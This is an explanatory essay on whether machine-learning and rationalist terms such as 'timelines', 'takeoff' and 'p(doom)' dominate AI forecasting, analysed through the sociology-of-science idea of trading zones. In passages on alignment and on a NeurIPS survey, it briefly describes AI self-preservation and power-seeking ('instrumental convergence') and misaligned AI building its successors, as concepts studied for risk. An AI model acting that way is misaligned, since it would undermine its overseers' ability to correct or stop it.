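# Power and vocabulary in AI forecasting: do machine-learning and rationalist terms crowd out other disciplines?

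## What are enforced, subversive and fractionated trading zones?

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Machine-learning researchers, economists, historians and scholars of international security all take part. Much of their shared discussion uses terms from machine learning and from the rationalist community, a network of writers around the web forum LessWrong. Machine-learning terms include "scaling" (improving AI models by making them larger and giving them more data and computing power). Rationalist terms include "timelines" (estimates of when AI will reach some named level of ability), "takeoff" (the passage from roughly human ability to far greater) and "p(doom)" (a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). A historian who joins the discussion has to decide whether to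 use these terms or ask the others to learn some history.

Historians and sociologists of science use the term "trading zone" for a setting in which groups with different languages and aims work together without agreeing on what their shared objects mean. In 2007, Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman sorted trading zones into four types, two of which involve pressure. In an enforced zone, the weaker side keeps speaking its own language and may never learn the stronger side's. "Enforced" therefore does not mean that one side's vocabulary dominates the discussion.

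### How physicists and engineers traded

Peter Galison, a historian of physics, brought the term "trading zone" into the study of science, most fully in his book *Image and Logic* (1997). He was responding to Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that a scientific revolution changes the meaning of basic terms so much that neither side can fully translate the other. Galison wanted to show that physics holds together across such breaks because experimenters and instrument makers continue their own work while theory changes. But the more independence he gave these groups, the more they looked like Kuhn's sealed communities, with separate journals and conferences and different views of what counted as proof. In *Trading with the Enemy*, a later essay, Galison recalls hoping that his picture of physics would resemble a New England stone wall and ending up with something more like plywood that was coming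 apart.

But the groups did work together. One case in *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from Galison's book, is the mass of the electron in the early twentieth century. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz both thought that this mass came entirely from the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field, but Abraham pictured a rigid sphere and Lorentz one that flattened as it moved. Einstein dropped the electromagnetic picture and started from clocks and rulers, so "mass" meant different things to the three of them. When experimenters measured the mass of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields, all three nevertheless accepted that the results bore on their theories. Lorentz at first conceded defeat. Einstein doubted that the experiment was done properly, but he still calculated predictions for it.

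Galison took his explanation from anthropologists, who knew of many peoples that trade without agreeing on what the goods mean. In one Colombian valley, peasants would secretly have a banknote baptised in place of a child, believing that the note would later return to its owner and bring other money with it. A landowner who sold a few eggs for such a note thought of it as ordinary cash, but the sale still went through because buyer and seller needed to agree on little besides the exchange.

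Peoples who trade regularly also tend to develop a language for it. A pidgin is a simplified language that speakers make from parts of at least two others, for a limited purpose. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for people to grow up speaking it. Galison's main scientific case is the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which set out in late 1940 to build microwave radar and put physicists and electrical engineers at neighbouring desks. Microwaves have wavelengths about as long as ordinary electrical components, so their energy leaks out of wires and resistors, and the engineers' usual circuit calculations failed. The theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger could start from Maxwell's equations, the full theory of electromagnetic fields, but solving them afresh for each piece of equipment was far too slow for designing radar sets.

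As the war went on, Schwinger took up a habit of the engineers. They would replace a complicated device, such as a loudspeaker, with an imaginary circuit of simple parts that gave the same output for the same input. Schwinger worked out such "equivalent circuits" for microwave equipment. Galison insists that this was a pidgin and not a translation from physics into engineering, because Schwinger's glossary matched newly calculated quantities with newly built hardware, and neither had been part of anyone's work before. After the war, universities turned the pidgin into courses, and students could train in microwave electronics without belonging to field theory or to traditional radio engineering. At that point, in Galison's terms, it had become a creole.

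### Four types of zone

Collins, Evans and Gorman think Galison described one solution among several. Their paper *Trading zones revisited* (2017) restates and extends the scheme they published ten years earlier. They use "trading zone" for any cooperation in which difficulties of translation cause tension, and call cooperation without such difficulties merely "trade".

Collins and colleagues classify each case by how much coercion brings about the cooperation and how far the groups have merged by the end. Dividing each of these two scales in half gives the four types below. The imperial example comes from Galison's discussion of extreme domination, and the other three come from Collins and colleagues.

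| Type of zone | How cooperation comes about | What happens to the languages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlanguage | Willingly | They merge into a new one | Biochemistry |
| Fractionated | Willingly | They stay distinct and overlap in part | Gravitational-wave physicists and astronomers before the first detections |
| Subversive | Under pressure | One displaces the other | London remaking Delhi, as older imperial histories told it |
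| Enforced | Under pressure | They stay distinct | Galley slaves and their master |

Biochemistry is the case closest to Galison's own account. Chemists and biologists took what they needed from each field's language to make a third language, and biochemistry now has its own students and departments.

The galley is a deliberately brutal example, in which only the master understands the work. A rower may not know that he is moving a ship, so long as he pulls the pole in response to the master's punishments and rewards. In 2017 Collins and colleagues put a much milder arrangement in the same category, the contractor who supplies a specified "deliverable". A gravitational-wave laboratory might order a seismometer with a specified sensitivity, location and computer-readable output. The installer need not know that there is a scientific instrument nearby, or that physicists will use the readings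 to discard stretches of data spoiled by ground tremors.

They extend the cell once more, to multidisciplinary projects in which many specialists each contribute a piece and none sees the whole. They are openly pessimistic about these projects. Somebody has to understand how the pieces fit, which takes a manager fluent in every discipline involved, and they complain that funders usually expect the pieces to fit together by themselves.

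A subversive zone also involves pressure, but the weaker group gives up its own terms and comes to use those of the stronger group. Galison says older histories of empire described this pattern, with London reshaping Delhi and Paris reshaping Dakar while the conquered did not change the conquerors. He does not believe those histories, for reasons explained below.

### The two kinds of fractionated zone

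In a fractionated zone, the partners cooperate willingly but share only a fraction of their ways of life. What they share may be an object. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer coined the term "boundary object" in 1989, in a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Amateurs gathered specimens to document the wildlife of California, and professionals in different fields put the same specimens to different uses, without everyone having to agree on what the specimens were for. Star and Griesemer described such objects as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs", with enough common structure for every party to recognise them (quoted in Shibarshina, 2019, *New Trading Zones in Contemporary Universities*). Maps and standard forms can also be boundary objects.

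Collins and colleagues rightly warn that people often use the term "boundary object" loosely. Almost anything that two groups both mention could pass for one. The term explains something only if the object lets the groups coordinate while they still disagree about what it means. Galison adds another limit, comparing a boundary object to the word list of a trading language without its grammar. Groups can collect and use such objects side by side for decades, as they did at Berkeley, without creating a new field.

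The shared fraction may also be a language, as in interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a specialty without the ability to do its practical work. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans contrast it with contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work. Collins himself is the model case. He spent years among physicists looking for gravitational waves, and according to a review in American Scientist, he can discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he can neither run the experiments nor work through the mathematics.

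Not everyone in a group needs this fluency. Gravitational-wave physicists had to alert astronomers to possible signals quickly, so that telescopes could search the same part of the sky for light or radio waves. They sent some members to spend time among astronomers and learn how they think. Collins and colleagues call these people ambassadors, and quote a December 2016 email in which one physicist tells the others that their astronomer partners would prefer too many alerts to too few. Recruits can also connect two groups. An astrophysicist who joined the gravitational-wave project already knew from training how astrophysicists reason, and learned the new group's language after arriving.

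Galison and Collins disagree about what such a person has learned. Collins thinks the person has learned the specialists' own language and lacks only the practice. Galison thinks the person has learned one register of that language, the stripped-down talk that physicists use over lunch or on the way out of the laboratory, when they leave the mathematics aside. He does not regard this register as inferior, but if he is right, an outsider can sound like a specialist and still know only the part of the language that specialists use for informal conversation.

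People with openly opposed interests can also manage a partial exchange. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's research on disputes over water in the Florida Everglades, where regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farmers wanted incompatible things and some early meetings broke down. They kept their values but found terms in which they could negotiate a limited set of recommendations on water management.

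### A language test and a power test

Collins and colleagues give no procedure for deciding which cell an ongoing discussion belongs in. The two tests used from here on are an interpretation of their axes, not part of their theory.

The language test is whether one group's language is replacing another's or both persist. The best evidence is how members of the weaker group speak among themselves, because people often change how they speak for outsiders without giving up their own language. James Bjorken and Sidney Drell, for example, remained theorists when they wrote the first volume of their 1960s textbook of quantum field theory for experimenters. That volume gave rules for calculating, while the second gave theorists the proofs. Galison points out that a central symbol even changed its meaning between the volumes. For the experimenters it stood for the wave function of a single particle,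 and for the theorists it was an operator that could create and destroy particles at every point in space and time.

An economist who says "timelines" at a workshop on AI may be doing the same thing. If "timelines" also appears in that economist's writing for other economists, and an older economic term has disappeared from it, that is evidence of replacement. If the older term is still in daily use there, both languages persist, even if rationalist vocabulary is common at the workshop. A mixed language may also have formed, with working parts from both sides, as in biochemistry. A list of shared words is not enough to tell which of these has happened, because one also has to know what the words replaced and how people use them.

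The test of power is whether the weaker party can bear the consequences of refusing. It might refuse to take part at all, or it might take part but refuse the vocabulary. For a galley slave, only refusing to take part matters, since nobody cares what language he speaks. In a subversive zone, refusing the vocabulary matters more. A scholar who avoids the word "takeoff" loses very little if the only result is a puzzled question, but a good deal if it means losing funding, publication or a hearing with officials. Which consequences are bearable is a judgement, and it will differ between a tenured professor and a student looking for a first job.

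It also matters where the pressure to collaborate comes from. Galison observes that the Radiation Laboratory's engineers could not have made effective circuits without the physicists, and that the physicists could not have designed the apparatus without the engineers. Neither group could easily leave the collaboration, but this was mostly because of the war, not pressure from the other group. A discipline might likewise feel unable to ignore AI because the subject is important, which is a different complaint from being unable to ignore AI forecasters.

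The power test is stricter than Collins and colleagues' own use of "enforced". They apply the term to the seismometer installer because the understanding is all on the customer's side, but the installer can turn the job down and so is not coerced by this test. They concede that payment is less brutal than slavery, and one of their stories suggests how different the two can be. The Cardiff group once hired a software firm to write a program for its experiments, expecting the firm to adapt as it came to understand the research. The firm would do only what the contract specified and charged extra for any change, which frustrated the group, even though it was supposedly the master. The group eventually hired its own programmer, who became part of the research team. It therefore seems better to keep "enforced" for cases where the supplier cannot reasonably say no, and to call the rest contracting.

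By these tests, the complaint that machine-learning and rationalist terms dominate AI forecasting points to a subversive zone, because the complaint is that everyone is coming to talk alike. This would happen little in an enforced zone, where the weaker side would hand over its results but still speak its own language. Evidence that economists and historians now say "scaling" and "takeoff" among themselves would therefore count against enforcement.

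To establish that a trading zone is enforced, one would have to show that the outside disciplines still have their own languages. One would also have to show that a stronger party, perhaps an AI company, a funder or a government office, takes specified pieces of work from them, such as a growth model or a historical case study, and alone decides how those pieces fit together. Finally, the people supplying the work would have to be unable to refuse without serious loss. Some part of AI forecasting could meet all these conditions (a later section assesses whether any does), but heavy use of rationalist vocabulary would not be evidence that it does.

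Displacement need not be a loss. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they believed burning things gave off, but now explain it by oxygen, and few would want the old word back. The typology classifies what happened to the languages and how much pressure there was, but not which language was better. It also has no separate cell for a group that freely drops its own terms because it has found more useful ones. The two axes place that group beside biochemistry, as a willing merger, even though no in-between language has formed. Determining whether AI terms spread by merit therefore requires evidence about their use.

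### Exchanges that mix the types

From the start, Collins, Evans and Gorman allowed for one kind of trading zone to sit inside another, and for a single collaboration to move between kinds over time. Gravitational-wave research moved in this way. In the early years, astronomers resented the word "Observatory" in the name of LIGO, the large American detector, because they saw it as a physics experiment that had observed nothing. That complaint no longer applied once LIGO had detected gravitational waves, and by 2017 Collins and colleagues saw astronomers and physicists starting to merge into one community. They expected that it would soon be wrong to call the field a trading zone.

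Trading zones can also start very small. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists were calculating the same quantity, the number of curves of a certain type on a certain surface, and each group found the other's methods baffling. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians 2,682,549,425. Then the mathematicians found an error in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'. Galison writes that, for a moment, the two groups shared a trading zone that consisted of one number. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed. Neither group dominated the other, and no outside authority was pressing them to work together.

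Other cases do not fit neatly into any cell. The Motu, a people of what is now Papua New Guinea, used a simplified form of their language to trade pots and sea products for game. Foreigners began to learn it in the 1870s. When the British set up colonial rule, their police, many of whom were not native speakers of Motu, adopted the simplified language and expanded it for use in government. Galison adds that the men they arrested often had high standing in their villages and brought "Police Motu" home from prison, adding to its prestige. The language that spread under British rule was thus an enlarged local pidgin rather than English. Coercion and admiration both helped it spread, in proportions that would still have to be worked out.

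In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), published in a collection on trading zones that Gorman edited, Galison answers the objection that "trade" suggests a bargain between equals and so hides domination. He replies that unequal groups trade constantly and that the stronger one seldom comes through unchanged. French impressionists borrowed from Japanese prints, and enslaved people greatly changed the societies that enslaved them. He doubts that a gap in power has ever been so wide that the weaker side contributed nothing, though he can imagine one. If he is right, purely subversive and purely enforced zones are the ends of a scale, and actual cases fall between them.

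The radar work lends the doubt some support. Before the war, radio engineers ranked well below theoretical physicists, and the physicists controlled the radar programme. Some linguists have argued that when unequal groups build a language together, the stronger group tends to supply the vocabulary and the weaker group the grammar. Galison suspects that something similar happened at the Radiation Laboratory, with the physicists supplying the terms and the engineers the methods of calculation, though he does not claim that the pattern is universal. Schwinger learned from the engineers to ignore whatever did not affect the output, and after the war he applied the same habit to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. This helped lead him to renormalization, the procedure that gets finite predictions out of that theory. Counting only the terms used at the laboratory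 would have suggested that the physicists dominated the exchange, and would have missed the engineers' influence on physics.

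## Which terms do AI forecasters use, and where did they come from?

AI forecasters mix machine-learning and rationalist terms. The machine-learning terms mostly describe how people build and test AI models. "Training compute", for example, is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and a "benchmark" is a standard set of test problems. The rationalist terms mostly describe what might happen and how confident the speaker is. Several are older than the current AI boom, and much of the reasoning behind them came from economics, statistics and psychology.

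### Two vocabularies in one forecast

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used both machine-learning and rationalist terms in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had just estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The update concluded that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Its evidence includes benchmark trends and estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and it describes the implications using the terms "timelines", "takeoff" and "misaligned".

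*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a LessWrong post from the previous year (Greenblatt, 2025), likewise uses facts about scaling to reach a conclusion it calls a "timeline update". It reports that METR's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model completes half the time, had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, might bring much faster progress than this.

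Engineers and rationalists overlap, and the same people often use both groups' terms. When Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) estimated in 2016 how soon AI might transform the world, he relied heavily on three machine-learning researchers whom he knew through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One was Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic.

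Terms from different vocabularies are still sometimes hard to relate to each other. The AI Futures Project used to forecast the "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if it meant losing all its human programmers, by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to such a system, or whether any finite one would. They added two other ways of estimating its arrival, one from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and one from revenue. There is no agreed way to convert a time horizon, which is a measurement, into the Automated Coder, which is a guess about what a company would choose.

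"Recursive self-improvement", or RSI, has a similar problem. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it for readers of the news site Axios as an AI model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. But the same article reports an OpenAI employee describing AI systems that run experiments "as directed by humans". Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code, but that figure alone can't settle whether RSI has begun, because people may still have directed much of the work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to.

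### From "intelligence explosion" to "takeoff"

The idea behind RSI goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people could. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

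The phrase "intelligence explosion" lets a speaker refer to Good's whole argument in two words, but it also makes it easy to forget an assumption about speed. Suppose A is a machine's ability at AI research, and A grows at the rate cAᵏ, where c is a positive constant. If k is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If k is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite ability at a finite date. If k is less than 1, each doubling takes longer. The machine improves itself in all three cases, but the result looks much like an explosion only when k is greater than 1. Good's premises do not determine the value of k. They also do not show that thinking is enough, since a new machine may also need chips, electricity and months of experiments.

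Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community who popularised the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), treated it as a question about investment. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", or what an AI gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He calls this growth rate an open problem.

"Takeoff" gave people a way to discuss the speed of the change separately from its date. The term was in use by 2011, when the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) recorded a conversation in which Karnofsky questioned how likely a "hard takeoff" was to happen in the way that Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, expected. Some people call a very fast takeoff "FOOM". In the best-known argument about it, the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky and doubted that one project's AI would suddenly outgrow the rest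 of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange.

Recent forecasts give takeoff a start and an end. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, they calculated, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Defining takeoff this way is much clearer than calling it "fast", but both endpoints concern what AI can do, so the definition leaves out how quickly hospitals, armies or factories would change. Someone who thinks those changes matter most may have strong opinions about the future of AI but none about takeoff in this sense.

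### Timelines and transformative AI

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who give "timelines" now usually have some form of superintelligence in mind. The post lists six things a person might be timing, including the development of a system with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of all humans. Two people who both say "my timelines are five years" could disagree by decades about when any one of these will happen.

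Someone who uses the word without naming a milestone assumes that listeners know which one is meant and that reaching it is an event with a date. Mowshowitz concedes that RSI will have no single starting moment but thinks it is still useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun. That seems fair, since people speak usefully of the start of the Industrial Revolution without being able to name the day. But "how long do we have?" has no single answer when abilities arrive in an unexpected order. For example, an AI that can do most AI research but cannot run a warehouse has passed some milestones and not others.

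The AI Futures Project defines its milestones. In the November update, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. A later milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

In 2016, Karnofsky was already writing about "shorter" and "longer" timelines without explaining the word, but he carefully defined "transformative AI", the development he was timing. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that left much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition with several alternatives. One was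 AI able to do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Another was AI able to perform all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a transition. AI-based surveillance or weapons could also count if they became powerful enough to be the main cause of such a transition.

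The advantage of "transformative AI" over older terms was that a system did not have to resemble a person to qualify. "High-level machine intelligence", a term from expert surveys, meant AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. An AI that sped up one important science might be transformative long before it met that standard. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) similarly argued that terms like "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) direct most concern towards AI that is human-like or sufficiently general.

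But anyone who calls AI "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense needs some view of how large the Industrial Revolution was and what caused it. Karnofsky thought that new technologies and ideas had largely driven both the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which not every historian would accept. The comparison also apparently conveyed little to people unfamiliar with Open Philanthropy's work. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, on which the first industrial revolution produced a much larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars.

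### Alignment and p(doom)

To "align" an AI is to make it pursue the goals its developers intend or, more ambitiously, goals that are good for everyone. Rationalists used to discuss much of this as "Friendly AI", and the 2013 book of Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson still introduced him as the foremost researcher on Friendly AI. In 2026, forecasters write about whether companies can align a superhuman AI researcher. Rationalist vocabulary has thus changed, and "alignment" is easier to use in a technical paper than "friendly", which suggests companionship.

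Calling an AI system "misaligned" can mean that it is capable but trying to do the wrong thing, as opposed to making mistakes. This assumes that the system has something like goals. Forecasters who worry about misalignment often add "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to keep itself running and to gain power, because both would help it succeed. The argument is strongest for an AI that plans consistently towards one end, and weaker for one whose behaviour varies from task to task. The word "alignment" also leaves open whose intentions count, so an AI perfectly aligned with a dictator could still harm the dictator's subjects.

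The programmer Tim Tyler used "P(doom)" on LessWrong in May 2009, which seems to be the earliest known use. He was a sceptic who wanted to know why people had so consistently overestimated the chance of doom, from AI or other causes, and he suspected that attention-seeking was part of the reason. The term became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and by then it usually meant the risk from AI.

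In the LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) urged people worried about AI to drop the term. Some people use it to mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, some within a century or two, and some the chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving this century, gives extinction a 50% chance if it does, and ignores other ways for AI to cause extinction. That person's p(doom) could be 50% or 10%, depending on whether they assume superintelligence arrives. "Doom" is also unclear. A commenter under King's post imagines two people who both expect AI to take power from humanity without killing anyone. One reports a p(doom) of 90% and the other 5%, because only the first counts loss of power as doom.

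In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that his own impression was above 50%, but that his view after taking other people's opinions into account was 10–20%.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* suggests why it may once have mattered less whether p(doom) meant the chance of doom soon after AGI or the chance of doom ever. In the classic scenario, a hard takeoff quickly gives one AI a decisive advantage. If that AI is going to cause a catastrophe, it does so within a few years, so the two probabilities are nearly the same. Now that people worry about a wider range of scenarios, the probabilities differ. On this account, p(doom) made most sense to people who already believed in a fast takeoff.

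King also complains that the term has become a way for people to show which group they belong to. This is a problem for outsiders, who may signal agreement just by answering the question. Still, a vague number can be more informative than "I'm quite worried". Someone who says 0.1% and someone who says 50% probably disagree about more than definitions.

### Borrowed ways of reasoning

When forecasters say they have "updated", they mean that new evidence has changed their probability for something. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. A forecaster starts with a "prior", the probability before seeing the evidence, and multiplies its odds by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and sees evidence three times likelier if the claim is true ends up at odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. A prior of zero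 stays at zero whatever the evidence. Good was a Bayesian, and according to the technology site Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data.

Forecasters also sometimes invoke a Bayesian rule about updates against each other. If a person expects the coming evidence, on average, to raise a probability, the probability should already be higher, so someone who keeps revising in the same direction looks suspicious. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", moved one forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Mowshowitz told people who had revised their timelines after METR's report that they should have made many of those updates months earlier. Saying "I changed my mind" would have invited less of this criticism.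 The word "update" fits best when the evidence bears on a clear claim. When a forecaster changes the model or decides that the question was badly put, there may be no fixed set of probabilities to update.

Forecasters use "crux" for the point that a disagreement depends on. King's post has several examples: whether today's type of language model can ever become AGI, whether AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, and whether superintelligence would be hard to align. Finding a crux can save hours of argument. But people who look for one assume that the dispute depends on a few separable claims. Two people who disagree about what counts as evidence, or about whose losses matter, may never find one.

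Expected utility, which weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability, comes from economics and decision theory. Karnofsky reasoned much like this in 2016. He thought great uncertainty was the only defensible view of when transformative AI would arrive, but he put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more. Because the change would be as large as the Industrial Revolution, that chance was enough to help make AI a major priority for his organisation. Alignment closely resembles what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party hires another whose interests differ and whose work is hard to observe. The resemblance does not by itself show that the idea came from economics.

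Rationalists also took a good deal from psychology. Yudkowsky's (2006) chapter for a book on global catastrophes started from experiments on predictable errors in reasoning. Karnofsky's team was studying the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who researches forecasting and had received funding from Open Philanthropy. Tetlock calls people with unusually good forecasting records "superforecasters". The term is now a credential, and *Introducing AI 2027* presents Eli Lifland as a superforecaster.

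Some borrowed terms have changed meaning. In psychology, taking the "outside view" means setting aside the details of a case and asking how similar cases turned out. For example, a person planning a kitchen renovation would look up how long other people's renovations took. In arguments about p(doom), some LessWrong writers use the phrase to mean something closer to averaging in other people's opinions. Others on the site object that the main difficulty is choosing which past cases are similar enough, and that this is very hard for superintelligence.

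This borrowing makes it less clear that rationalist language is displacing the language of other fields. As at the wartime radar laboratory, one group may be supplying the terms and others the methods, so counting distinctive words would exaggerate the rationalists' influence. But the radar engineers worked alongside the physicists and could object when a physicist misused their methods. Hanson is only one economist, and other writers can take expected utility from a textbook without an economist's agreement.

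### One sentence in other disciplines' terms

The sentence "short timelines and a fast takeoff raise p(doom)" means that catastrophe is more likely if AI reaches some milestone soon and then improves quickly. It omits the reasons. Lifland and colleagues give some of them, arguing that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in a very bad position. To restate the sentence for another discipline, a writer has to choose among such reasons, so each version below is longer, and none includes a number as convenient as p(doom).

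An economist might say that if AI can soon replace researchers cheaply, and if further research keeps bringing large improvements, AI's capabilities will grow faster than companies' spending on safety. Companies would then take too much risk, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. This version keeps the link between speed and danger. "Takeoff" becomes a question about returns to research, which is the k of the earlier equation. "Timelines" becomes a set of dates, since AI will become cheaper than people at different times in different jobs. This version mostly leaves out AI that pursues its own goals, because companies make the dangerous decisions, but it lets the economist ask who should pay for the risk and how much growth it would be worth giving up to reduce it.

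The historian has more trouble, because there is no past case of human extinction to study. A possible version is that when a new technology gives its first owners a large advantage before governments understand it, those owners can make arrangements that are hard to undo. Lack of time still matters, because institutions need time to respond. This version drops the probability and most of the doom, but it lets the historian ask who would gain from a rapid change, who would lose, and what people at the time could have done differently. The historian can also treat forecasts as documents with authors and dates. Salvaggio reads the METR report in roughly this way, pointing out that Anthropic commissioned it, that the company redacted METR's most useful evidence, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. These facts don't make the estimate wrong, but the phrase "we updated on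 the METR report" leaves them out.

A security scholar might say that if governments expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI soon, each has reason to race, steal the other's models or even attack first, and that rapid progress leaves less time to correct a misunderstanding. In this version, "short timelines" matter even if they are wrong, because a government may act on a false belief that its rival is about to win. That is hard to express in the original sentence, which is about what AI will do rather than what rivals think it will do. The scholar's version may also leave out misaligned AI, unless the scholar treats it as another adversary.

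Some AI forecasters already draw on security work. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) list wargames among their methods in *AI 2027*, and they warn in the November 2026 update that China could probably steal the recipe for training a Superhuman AI Researcher. Security specialists are also adapting rationalist terms for their own purposes. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. An official could act on the answers without estimating p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, though someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

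## How far have these terms spread to other disciplines?

The vocabulary of AI forecasting could be common at forecasting workshops but rare in economics or history journals. Four kinds of evidence would suggest that it dominates a discipline. Scholars there might use the borrowed terms more often than their own terms for the same ideas. They might cite AI forecasters who seldom cite them back. Surveys might ask them questions that make sense only in the forecasters' terms. Government advisory panels might include few scholars from the discipline.

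The most direct evidence that these terms have spread to a discipline is their use in its own journals. Other evidence, such as citations and panel membership, can mislead, because a discipline may cite AI forecasters mainly to criticise them, and a panel of computer scientists can write a report in plain English. Most of the available studies are about panels and collaboration, and none seem to count forecasting terms across economics, history and security journals.

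### What AI researchers recognise

Even people who build AI often don't know the rationalist terms. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the 111 who replied were academics. Field asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows the share of respondents who had at most heard of each term.

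| Term | Rough meaning | All | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to survive and gain power | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
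| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend directly on which others | 41% | 44% |

The paper's abstract states that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. If 63% knew at most the name, the remaining 16% or so must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

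Some of this unfamiliarity is ordinary specialisation. More than 40% of respondents were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization and with Markov random fields, two terms that Field took from Stanford machine-learning courses. But far more academics were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence (70%) than with empirical risk minimization (26%). "Alignment" has spread much further than the other safety terms, and 47% of respondents knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

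Ideas can also spread without their names. Although most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what the term describes. Counting uses of the phrase would miss this agreement. However, these respondents may not have got the idea from AI safety research, since science fiction often features machines that refuse to be switched off.

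Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about alignment, which could explain part of the correlation.

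Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety were probably more likely to do so. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. The terms may therefore be even less familiar to machine-learning researchers in general. But Field did not ask about "takeoff", "timelines" or "p(doom)", which are easier to pick up in conversation and may be better known. Field also uses "timelines" in an unusual way. In the paper, people who prefer "shorter AGI timelines" want AGI to arrive sooner, whereas forecasters with short timelines expect it to.

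### AI safety and AI ethics

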